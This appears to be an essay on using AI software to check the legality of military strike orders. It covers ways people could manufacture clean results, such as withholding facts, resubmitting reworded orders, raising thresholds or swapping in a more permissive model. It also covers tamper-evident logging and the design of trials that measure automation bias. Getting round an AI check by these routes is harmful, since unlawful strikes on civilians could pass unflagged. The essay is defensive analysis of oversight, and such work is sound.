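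Lawyers also have something to lose. *On the Gaiser Nomination* (Fidell and Lepper, November 2026) opposes a judgeship for T. Elliot Gaiser, who has led the Office of Legal Counsel since August 2025 and was the administration's chief source of legal advice justifying the boat strikes. The prospect of such opposition should make lawyers more careful, though it is clearly not always enough. *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'* (Maurer, 2026) criticises a different opinion from the same office and warns about lawyers motivated to "get to yes". A software supplier that wants to renew its contract could have the same motive, without a named person having to defend each result.

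It is probably fairest to treat a clean result as one piece of evidence about what the officer honestly believed. Courts and inquiries should consider it only alongside the facts someone entered, the settings in use at the time and any earlier attempts to check the same order, because it has almost no value as evidence without them.

### Ways to manufacture a clean result

The easiest way to get a clean result is to enter only selected facts. The 2002 memo on Abu Zubaydah stated that it applied only to the facts the CIA had supplied, and the Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2014 that the agency had repeatedly given the Justice Department inaccurate information. In the radio post case, the evidence would be an order that doesn't mention anyone in the basement, a surveillance report that does, and a record showing that the commander had opened the report. To prevent this, a force could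 have the check draw directly on intelligence reports. It could also require every strike order to state who is at the target, with the source and date, and flag any order where the answer is "unknown". Neither measure works if someone keeps the report out of the system.

Chatbots often give different answers to the same question, so a commander whose order is flagged can also resubmit it until no flag appears. If a chatbot flagged a particular unlawful order nine times out of ten, and each attempt were independent, submitting the order seven times would give a 52% chance of at least one clean result (1 − 0.9⁷). Rewording it each time would probably increase that chance.

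Officers sometimes have good reason to ask again, though. If the check flags a clinic and the officer learns that it closed a year ago, they should add that fact and resubmit the order. The log needs to keep every version so that investigators can see whether the facts changed or only the wording did. A flag should stay attached to the order through every later attempt, until someone other than the commander records what new information resolved it.

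**Moving the threshold** affects many orders at once. In the radio post case, the developer raised it to reduce false alarms, but a commander might also request an increase just before an operation that would be flagged under the old setting. The change leaves a dated record with the name of whoever requested it. The log should also store each order's score, because "no flag" alone wouldn't show how close the order came to being flagged. Commanders shouldn't be able to change the settings used to check their own orders. Whoever approves a change should first see which recently flagged orders would have passed under the new setting.

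Replacing whoever objects is an older way to get a clean result. In August 2025 the senior military lawyer at US Southern Command, which oversees the Caribbean, warned that the planned boat strikes could expose service members to legal risk. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ overrules lawyer who warned boat strikes could 'legally expose' military*, which relays an NBC News report, says the Office of Legal Counsel overruled him. The Independent names him as Colonel Paul Meagher. Particle News reports that the Pentagon's chief spokesman said no lawyer at the Pentagon or Southern Command had objected through the chain of command. A written objection attached to the plan would have made it much easier to find out which account is right.

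Overruling a lawyer becomes legal cover when the next officer receives a file containing only the favourable opinion. The overruling is not itself the problem, since someone has to settle legal disagreements and the Office of Legal Counsel has the authority to do so.

A force can replace an AI check more easily than it can replace a colonel. In the simulated conflicts in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, one model chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and another chose 0.90. Those models are old, but a force that finds its check too strict can probably still find a more permissive one. The version history will show the switch if someone keeps it. Before switching, a force should run the old and new models on the same past orders, have a lawyer sign the reasons for the change, and carry over any unresolved flags.

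Treating silence as approval is the hardest method to detect. Fox News reported that a military lawyer was present when Admiral Frank Bradley authorised the second boat strike, but that it is unclear what advice the lawyer gave. If the lawyer said nothing, the admiral could still say that a lawyer was present, which might sound like approval. Software can be silent for even more reasons. It may have examined the order and found no problem, lacked the facts, or been offline. These cases look the same afterwards unless the log records whether the check ran and what information it used.

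The screen should never read "cleared" or "lawful". It could say "no flag raised" and list what the check didn't assess, such as whether anyone survived the first strike. The officer should then have to enter their own reason for thinking the order lawful. Similarly, a force could count a lawyer's presence as advice only if someone recorded what the lawyer said.

### When military lawyers lose influence

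Most of these rules depend on a lawyer who can say no to a commander. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Some accounts count only the Army and Air Force, apparently because an acting officer held the Navy post. Nine months later the Air Force post was still vacant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*.

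It is unclear how much this affected the boat strikes. A retired Air Force lawyer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the services' top lawyers implement policy more than they make it, and would have had little say over whether to designate a group as terrorists. Another said the Office of Legal Counsel often acts without consulting them, but their experience can be valuable when it does consult them. The effect may be greater at lower levels. Former Pentagon lawyers warn in Just Security that legal limits on the use of force begin to break down when lawyers fear their careers depend on political loyalty.

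A software legality check would give a general and a lieutenant the same answer, whereas a human reviewer may fear for their career. One staff officer who called Rosenblatt's advice line had concluded that the people the military wanted to target didn't meet the standard for an enemy. Very senior political appointees then pressed the officer to help show unanimous agreement among military officers, and the officer feared that refusing would end their career. The software's advantage lasts only while the people applying the pressure can't change its settings.

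Anyone who can change the law that a legality check applies might not need to change its settings. A court found that the Pentagon had treated its memo on boat strikes as its "effective law and policy", the ACLU reported. One senator who read the memo said it was "broad enough to authorize just about anything", according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*. If the force's lawyers had to write the memo's conclusions into a legality check, it would give every officer who used it a clean result for strikes on suspected drug boats. Military lawyers would be under the same pressure to follow the memo, but individual lawyers can still write a dissent, ask who is on the boat, or refuse to sign.

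A force can limit this damage by keeping rules from treaties and its own published manual separate from rules that rest on a particular legal opinion. If a check passes an order only because of a secret memo, the officer should at least see that this is the reason.

Senior officers and lawyers argued through much of 2026 about how far the military should go in questioning orders. Rasmussen and Kwan (2026) argue in *Who Checks the President?* that checking contentious policies is a job for elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public. Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues (2026) stress in *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* that leaders must be able to raise legal concerns and challenge questionable orders without fear of retaliation. These positions are compatible in principle, because a policy can be contentious but lawful, but they conflict when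 a policy is contentious because it may be a crime.

The August essay in Just Security analyses comments by General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and discusses military leaders' role in addressing both legal constraints and strategic questions. A legality check covers only the legal constraints, but a clean result could end discussion of both, particularly if the lawyer was the officer who would have asked whether the operation was wise.

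In November 2025, Caine's legal adviser, Brigadier General Eric Widmar, advised him that commanders who conclude an order is unlawful should ask to retire rather than resign in protest or pick a fight to get fired, according to CNN's Bertrand and Cohen. Another official said it is not uncommon for lawyers to suggest leaving, according to the CNN report carried by KEYT. Widmar retired early in 2026, citing family reasons to Rutledge (2026) in *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*.

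The advice to retire keeps officers out of politics, but it also means their objections leave with them. A successor may find the order and a clean result from the legality check, with no sign that anyone had doubts. Retiring also takes time, and the order may be carried out before the officer leaves. A force that uses a legality check should let officers attach objections to the order, so that the objections remain after they leave.

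### Whether a log makes denial harder

A supporter of legality checks could argue that they create evidence against commanders instead of giving them cover. Suppose the threshold in the radio post case had stayed at 50, and the captain had seen a warning that people might be living in the building. The log would record the warning's text, when it appeared, and that the captain dismissed it eight seconds later. The captain could no longer claim that the possibility had never occurred to them. Without a check, prosecutors would have to infer the captain's awareness from other evidence.

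This is a strong argument, and mock jurors judged radiologists more harshly for overriding a correct AI, which suggests that it would work in practice. But a flag proves only that the officer received the information it contained. A warning that reads "residential district" shows that the captain knew of a risk, which might be enough for a court that accepts recklessness, but "surveillance report, 16:40: about 40 people in basement" comes much closer to proving the knowledge that the Rome Statute requires. Developers who want their check to deter crimes should therefore make its warnings specific.

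A log of who saw which information and who approved a strike could also settle disputes about who decided what. After the second boat strike, officials gave competing accounts of Hegseth's role, and Lawfare reports that Hegseth and the White House tried to shift the blame to Bradley by stressing that the decision was his.

All of this depends on who controls the log. A unit that can delete its own flags could destroy evidence far more easily than the CIA did in 2005, when it destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations, some of which showed waterboarding. A special prosecutor investigated, and in 2010 the Justice Department announced that nobody would face charges for destroying them.

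The log should therefore go automatically to an office outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general's, and nobody in the unit should be able to alter it. Engineers can make tampering visible by giving each entry a digital fingerprint calculated partly from the entry before it. If someone edits or deletes an entry, the later fingerprints will no longer match unless that person recalculates them all, so the outside office needs its own copy of the fingerprints. The military should keep the records for decades, because American law sets no time limit on prosecuting murder.

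A record is of little use if nobody outside the government can see it. In the boat-strike case, Engelmayer ordered the government to list everyone who had seen the memo, with the dates and purposes, letting it submit the list to him alone. The government asked him to withdraw the order, arguing that even this would violate the separation of powers. In October 2026 Engelmayer called its arguments baseless and refused. According to Kalmbacher (2026), in *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses*, the memo was still secret on 21 November, and the government still claimed that presidential privilege protected it. A government could fight just as hard to keep the log of a legality check secret. Defence lawyers need access too, since the log might show that a captain never received the warning that headquarters claims to have sent.

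If officers know that a flag could be used to convict them, some will avoid creating one. If the check is optional, they can skip it, or ask a chatbot on a personal phone as a hypothetical. Running the check automatically on every written strike order removes that choice, but a commander can still give the order by voice. Investigators would then have to compare the log with the record of weapons fired and ask about any strike that has no matching order.

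## Testing and auditing a check before and during use

With a few hundred officers and some carefully written exercises, a force could find out for itself whether a legality check does more good than harm. The work has four steps:

1. Before officers start using the check, measure how many unlawful orders they catch without it.
2. Run a trial in which chance decides who has the check and who doesn't.
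3. Use the results to set conditions for using it.
4. Monitor how officers behave once they have it, and regularly retest them without it.

The first step, measuring unaided performance, is the easiest to skip and the hardest to do later. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that this performance can drop within months of AI's introduction. A baseline taken after such a drop would be too low, making the check look better than it is.

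### Writing the seeded orders

The first two steps need seeded orders, which are fictitious unlawful orders that organisers place in an exercise to see whether officers catch them. It is best to pair each one with a lawful version, because otherwise an officer who refused everything would get a perfect score. The strike on the radio post, for example, could appear once with a surveillance report that mentions 40 people in the basement and once with a report that the building is empty. An officer who stops the first and passes the second has understood the problem.

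Several lawyers should classify each order without seeing one another's answers. If they can't agree, the order isn't useful for scoring officers, though it may be useful for testing commanders. The organisers should report results separately for each kind of order. An overall detection rate of 60% could mean that officers catch every order to shoot prisoners but almost no orders for strikes that would cause excessive harm to civilians.

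Rarity is a harder problem, because people miss more of the things they seldom see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An exercise full of unlawful orders would make officers look more vigilant than they are. But if only one order in 100 is unlawful and each takes three minutes to read, an officer needs five hours to reach a single seeded order. One in 20 is a reasonable compromise. Detection rates will probably be too high, but comparing officers with and without the check should still be informative.

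### Running the trial

Skitka's flight-simulator experiment is a good model because students with and without the automated aid faced the same unannounced events. A trial of a legality check should likewise give officers with and without the check the same orders, including some unlawful ones that it doesn't flag. Only those orders can reveal omission errors, where officers miss a problem because the check didn't flag it. If the check flagged every unlawful order in the trial, the trial would mainly measure whether officers respond to flags.

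The organisers could create misses by switching off some flags at random, but it would be better to run the check on a large set of seeded orders first and use the ones it misses. People may find those orders harder too, and the trial should include that difficulty. The mix of flagged and unflagged orders should match the check's real performance. The organisers can then answer the main question by counting how many unlawful orders pass in each group.

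A computer should assign officers to the groups, because commanders might give the check to their best or worst staff. Fewer than half of the cadets whom Kahn and colleagues invited completed the West Point survey, even for a little course credit, and officers who volunteer for a study of unlawful orders may be unusually careful. Officers who share a room will also talk, so the computer may need to assign whole headquarters rather than individual officers.

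The trial should last long enough for officers to get used to the check. Skitka's students flew for a little over an hour, but officers might need several weeks of clean results before the organisers introduce the orders that the check misses.

An officer counts as catching an unlawful order by refusing it, calling a lawyer, or sending it back with a question about the relevant fact. Skitka counted any button press, right or wrong, as evidence that a student had noticed the event. A similarly generous rule makes sense here, because a good question is often the right response to a doubtful order.

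How officers review orders is worth recording along with detection. The software can log how long they spend on each order and whether they open the intelligence behind it. Their conversations are also worth recording. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, describe a 1992 NASA simulator study in which an automatic checklist advised crews to shut down the less damaged of two engines. Three-quarters of those crews did so, compared with a quarter of crews using a paper checklist. Audio recordings showed that the crews with the automatic checklist discussed much less information before deciding.

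To measure felt responsibility, organisers could adapt two statements from Skitka's questionnaire, which asked whether the aid "allowed me to off-load responsibility" for each of two tasks. Students who agreed more strongly tended to miss more of the unannounced events, with a correlation of 0.44. They answered after the flights and may have been explaining mistakes they already suspected, so the correlation doesn't prove that feeling less responsible made them careless. But the questions take seconds to answer, and a difference between the groups would be worth investigating.

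The trial should also count correct flags that officers dismiss. After a disaster it can be hard to tell whether people trusted a machine too much or too little. French and Lindsay say the crew of the Vincennes believed their Aegis system when it misidentified an Iranian airliner as a fighter. Kahn and colleagues say Aegis identified the airliner correctly and the crew rejected the identification. The organisers of a trial can tell, because they know what the software displayed and what the right answer was.

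Finally, the force needs to know whether the check makes commanders more willing to give borderline orders. Organisers could give commanders ambiguous scenarios and ask them to write the orders, telling a random half that a legality check will review them. Lawyers who don't know which half an order came from would then rate its lawfulness. If the commanders who were told about the check write more unlawful orders, the check could do harm even if staff officers read orders as carefully as ever. A force has far fewer commanders than staff officers, so this will be the least precise part of the trial.

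### How many officers and orders it takes

Suppose that officers without the check catch 60% of the unlawful orders it misses, and the force wants to find out whether the rate falls to 45% among officers who have it. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power. If each officer judges one such order, the number needed in each group is:

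n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.45 and p is their average, 0.525. The answer is about 173 officers per group, or 346 in all. Smaller falls need far more officers:

| Catch rate without the check | Catch rate with the check | Officers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 23 |
| 60% | 45% | 173 |
| 60% | 50% | 388 |

A trial with 23 officers per group would probably detect a collapse in care, but it would miss a fall to 45% about four times in five, so a result of "no significant difference" in a trial that small is not reassuring.

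Giving each officer several seeded orders reduces the number of officers needed, but not in proportion, because an officer who is careless on one order tends to be careless on the others. If each officer judges five orders and the correlation between one officer's answers is 0.2, the force needs 1.8 times as many judgments (1 + 4 × 0.2) as it would with one order per officer, or 63 officers per group.

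The check may still be worth fielding after a significant fall in officers' catch rate. Suppose 173 officers with the check catch 45% of the unlawful orders it misses (95% confidence interval about 38% to 52%). If the check flags half of all unlawful orders and officers stop every flagged one, they need to catch only 20% of the rest to do as well as they did without it. At 45%, about 27 or 28 unlawful orders in every 100 would get through, compared with 40 without the check. The officers have become less careful, and the force should still try to fix that.

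The software needs its own test, and a perfect score can mislead. Software that misses 5% of unlawful orders would still have about a 4.6% chance of flagging all 60 seeded in a test set (0.95⁶⁰). At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score on 60 orders therefore puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require the software to flag about 300 in a row.

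Test results apply only to orders like those in the test. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time in early testing, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. A legality check might similarly become less accurate when an allied headquarters writes orders in a different format, or when the force enters a new theatre with little intelligence. The force should also hide its seeded orders from the supplier, who might otherwise tune the software to pass the test.

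### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Most of the conditions for use will be safeguards against over-reliance, and some obvious ones have failed in experiments. In Skitka's study of students working alone or in pairs, the researchers told some students they must verify every instruction from the aid. Some also saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Neither measure reduced errors. This isn't very surprising, since a label that appears only beside an alert can't remind anyone to look for a problem the aid has missed.

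Having officers record their own judgment first looks more promising, because they have to read the order before they know whether the check flagged it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think before using an AI's answer, for example by deciding first, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the AI's reasoning did. People disliked the designs that worked best, so officers may push to have the step removed.

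Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's result won't stop officers from changing their minds. The cadets in the experiment by Tossell and colleagues recorded a judgment first, and about half still changed it after the first recommendation. A force should therefore keep the officer's first answer. If an officer records a doubt and drops it after the check flags nothing, someone should ask what resolved the doubt.

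Entering judgments takes little time. If each one takes two minutes, 1,000 orders take about 33 hours. Just Security reports that American forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. Three officers, each working a 12-hour shift, could have entered 1,000 judgments in that time. Reading the orders properly would take much longer, but officers are supposed to do that anyway.

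Written reasons may help with some orders more than others. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) suggest that people who expect to justify how they reached a judgment may pay more attention, but that the benefit may be limited to judgments that require weighing all the available information. Deciding whether harm is excessive fits that description better than noticing one missing fact does. Justification also takes time. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, an experiment in which 40 people worked with an AI agent, those who expected to justify their strategy took longer.

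Written reasons can easily turn into form-filling. By the hundredth order, an officer may paste in "valid military objective, no civilians observed" without thinking. Stock text is harder to use for questions whose answers differ each time, such as who was last seen in the building, when, and by which source. The force could also require reasons only for strikes near civilians and for overridden flags.

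Holding people accountable for accuracy has some of the best experimental support. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer omission and commission errors when held accountable for accuracy or overall performance, but accountability for response times or for tracking the target did not have the same benefit. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not if they were accountable for their performance.

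The exception is *Automation Bias*, a study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in which making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Perhaps professionals already feel as accountable as an experiment can make them. Officers are more like pilots than students in this respect, so another memo telling them that they remain responsible will probably change little.

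Planting a few fake unlawful orders in each exercise could make accountability more concrete, because officers who read carefully would catch more of them than officers who skim. The results should go first to the officer and their trainers. If missing a fake order damages an officer's career, units will warn each other which orders are fake.

Another safeguard is for the check to show flags but never approvals. French and Lindsay would have AI pass on information neutrally, without suggesting what to do. They discuss US Marines' killings of civilians at Haditha, Iraq, in 2005, where the marines missed signs that a car was not carrying explosives, such as how high it was riding. Software could point out the car's ride height and leave the conclusion to the marines. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* describes research in which systems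 that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance, which then made people worse at detecting even obvious errors.

Removing approvals from the check's output stops officers from acting on a false statement that an order is lawful, but they may still take the absence of a flag as approval. The aid in Skitka's study never told students that all was well, and they still missed many of the events it didn't announce.

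Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values together. This might have stopped their cadets from switching back and forth, but they didn't test it. The approach suits decisions about proportionality, where an officer has to weigh harm to civilians against military gain. Using it for an order to kill prisoners would be a mistake, because the law prohibits killing them regardless of any military advantage.

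Little experimental evidence supports keeping a human legal adviser. In Skitka's study, a second person didn't reduce omission errors, but that person watched the same screen with the same aid. A lawyer has different training and can ask for more facts. The lawyer should read an order before seeing the check's result, to keep their judgment independent.

Lawyers can't read every order, so it matters which ones they choose. In the developer's test of 1,000 orders described earlier, lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 would have flagged about 100 more lawful orders and two more unlawful ones. A lawyer who read every order scoring between 50 and 69 would see both unlawful orders, and the reading would take about 34 hours at 20 minutes an order. The same number of orders picked at random from those with a clean result would contain, on average, about half an unlawful order. A small random sample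 is still useful for finding problems that the scores don't reflect.

Practising without the check has a precedent in navigation. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring celestial navigation when satellite systems took over, then restored the requirement. French and Lindsay explain that the fleet wanted a backup and sailors who could recognise when the electronics were wrong. Both reasons apply to a legality check. But the Navy's decision doesn't show how much practice is enough, and nobody has measured this for legal judgment. A force could begin by running one exercise in four without the check, then adjust that share based on its retests.

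### How official requirements compare

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It requires realistic testing and trained operators for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks. A block inside a missile would probably fall under it, but a chatbot or warning system that reviews orders at headquarters might not.

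That may change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum requiring the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Small Wars Journal (2026) reports a 90-day deadline, followed by annual reviews. Senator Ruben Gallego questioned the "compressed" schedule and asked how the department would prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the new version was due in early September, but the department does not appear to have published one by early December.

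Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision that states should train people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration isn't legally binding. A force that followed the training provision could still rely too much on AI, since explaining automation bias to Skitka's students did not reduce their omission errors.

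A provisional text from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, dated May 2025, goes further and calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". A force can't detect automation bias without testing for it, so the text comes closer to requiring the kind of trial described above. But it concerns autonomous weapons rather than software that reviews orders.

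Several proposals in Congress would add testing requirements. Just Security compares six Senate bills:

- Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require evidence that AI-enabled systems for using force make no more errors than trained human operators.
- Senator Adam Schiff's would require tests with a realistic civilian presence, an assessment of how people and machines interact, and operators who assess outputs for compliance with the law.
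- A bill from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would make the department study how AI affects skill retention and where it degrades human performance.
- Bills from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, from Kelly alone, and from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed also deal with testing, oversight or human judgment.

Slotkin's standard, if applied to missed unlawful orders, would rule out the weaker checks that can become harmful just because officers take less care. Schiff's bill comes closest to requiring tests of officers and software together. But Just Security finds that the bills don't explain what effective training should involve or how it should address automation bias, and that they give little guidance on what a successful test should show. A force could probably satisfy most of the bills without counting the unlawful orders that officers miss when the software doesn't flag them.

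The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill includes standards for human judgment, testing requirements and a central repository for incident reports, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The repository could help units learn about unlawful orders that one another's checks missed, provided they report those that someone caught as well as those that ended in deaths. The House committee's version would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, lawmakers also want it to cover target selection. That would make the directive much more likely to apply to a legality check.

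Gila Herald's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill* describes an amendment that would label all AI outputs in order to "prompt appropriate human validation". Labels are easy to add and help people know what they are reading, but nobody should count on them to make officers check, given that Skitka's "Verify" prompt failed.

### Signs of failure in use

The force should decide before the trial what each result would lead it to do. The conditions for use should then name the software version and threshold, the kinds of orders the check may review, and who reads an order when it is offline. Once units have the check, their ordinary records will give early warnings. Most of these signs also have innocent explanations:

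| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to look at next |
|---|---|---|
| Review times keep shrinking | Officers have become more practised | Whether they still open the intelligence reports |
| Officers ask lawyers fewer questions | Staff write clearer orders | Whether lawyers find problems in a sample of those orders |
| Officers dismiss most flags within seconds | Most flags are false alarms | How often they dismiss correct flags in exercises |
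| Written reasons become identical | The orders are very similar | Whether the reasons match the facts of each strike |
| Officers' first judgments almost never raise a doubt | The orders are lawful | How many seeded orders they catch |
| The unit issues many more strike orders | The fighting has intensified | The total number of unlawful orders that pass, as well as the rate |

Tech Policy Press warns that a system can look successful because people get through more work, even as it weakens the vigilance they will need later. A headquarters that reports faster approvals as a benefit of the check should therefore have to report its latest seeded-order results alongside them.

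The force should retest officers both with and without the check, at least once a year and after every change to the model or threshold. If one unit's officers catch 45% of 60 seeded orders, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the force should combine results from several units before drawing conclusions about small changes.

The force should suspend the check if more seeded unlawful orders pass with it than passed without it in the baseline. It shouldn't wait for the difference to become statistically significant, because unlawful orders may be getting through in the meantime. If the check flags nothing in a real order and the resulting attack is unlawful, the force should stop using the check for that kind of order until investigators know why. It should also suspend the check if an update hasn't been tested.

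Suspending the check requires more than switching it off, because officers may have become worse at catching unlawful orders on their own. Suppose 40 of every 100 unlawful orders passed before the check was introduced. The check flags half, but officers now catch only 15% of the rest, so between 42 and 43 pass. When officers are retested without the check, they catch 47%, down from 60%. The check has left the force worse off, but if the force switched it off overnight and changed nothing else, 53 would pass.

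The force should instead forbid anyone to rely on a clean result, have a lawyer read every strike order, and slow strikes to a pace those lawyers can manage. The software can keep running, but its flags should appear only after an officer and a lawyer have decided. Officers should practise without it until they catch at least as many seeded orders as they did in the original baseline. The force should also run a new trial before letting them rely on the check again.
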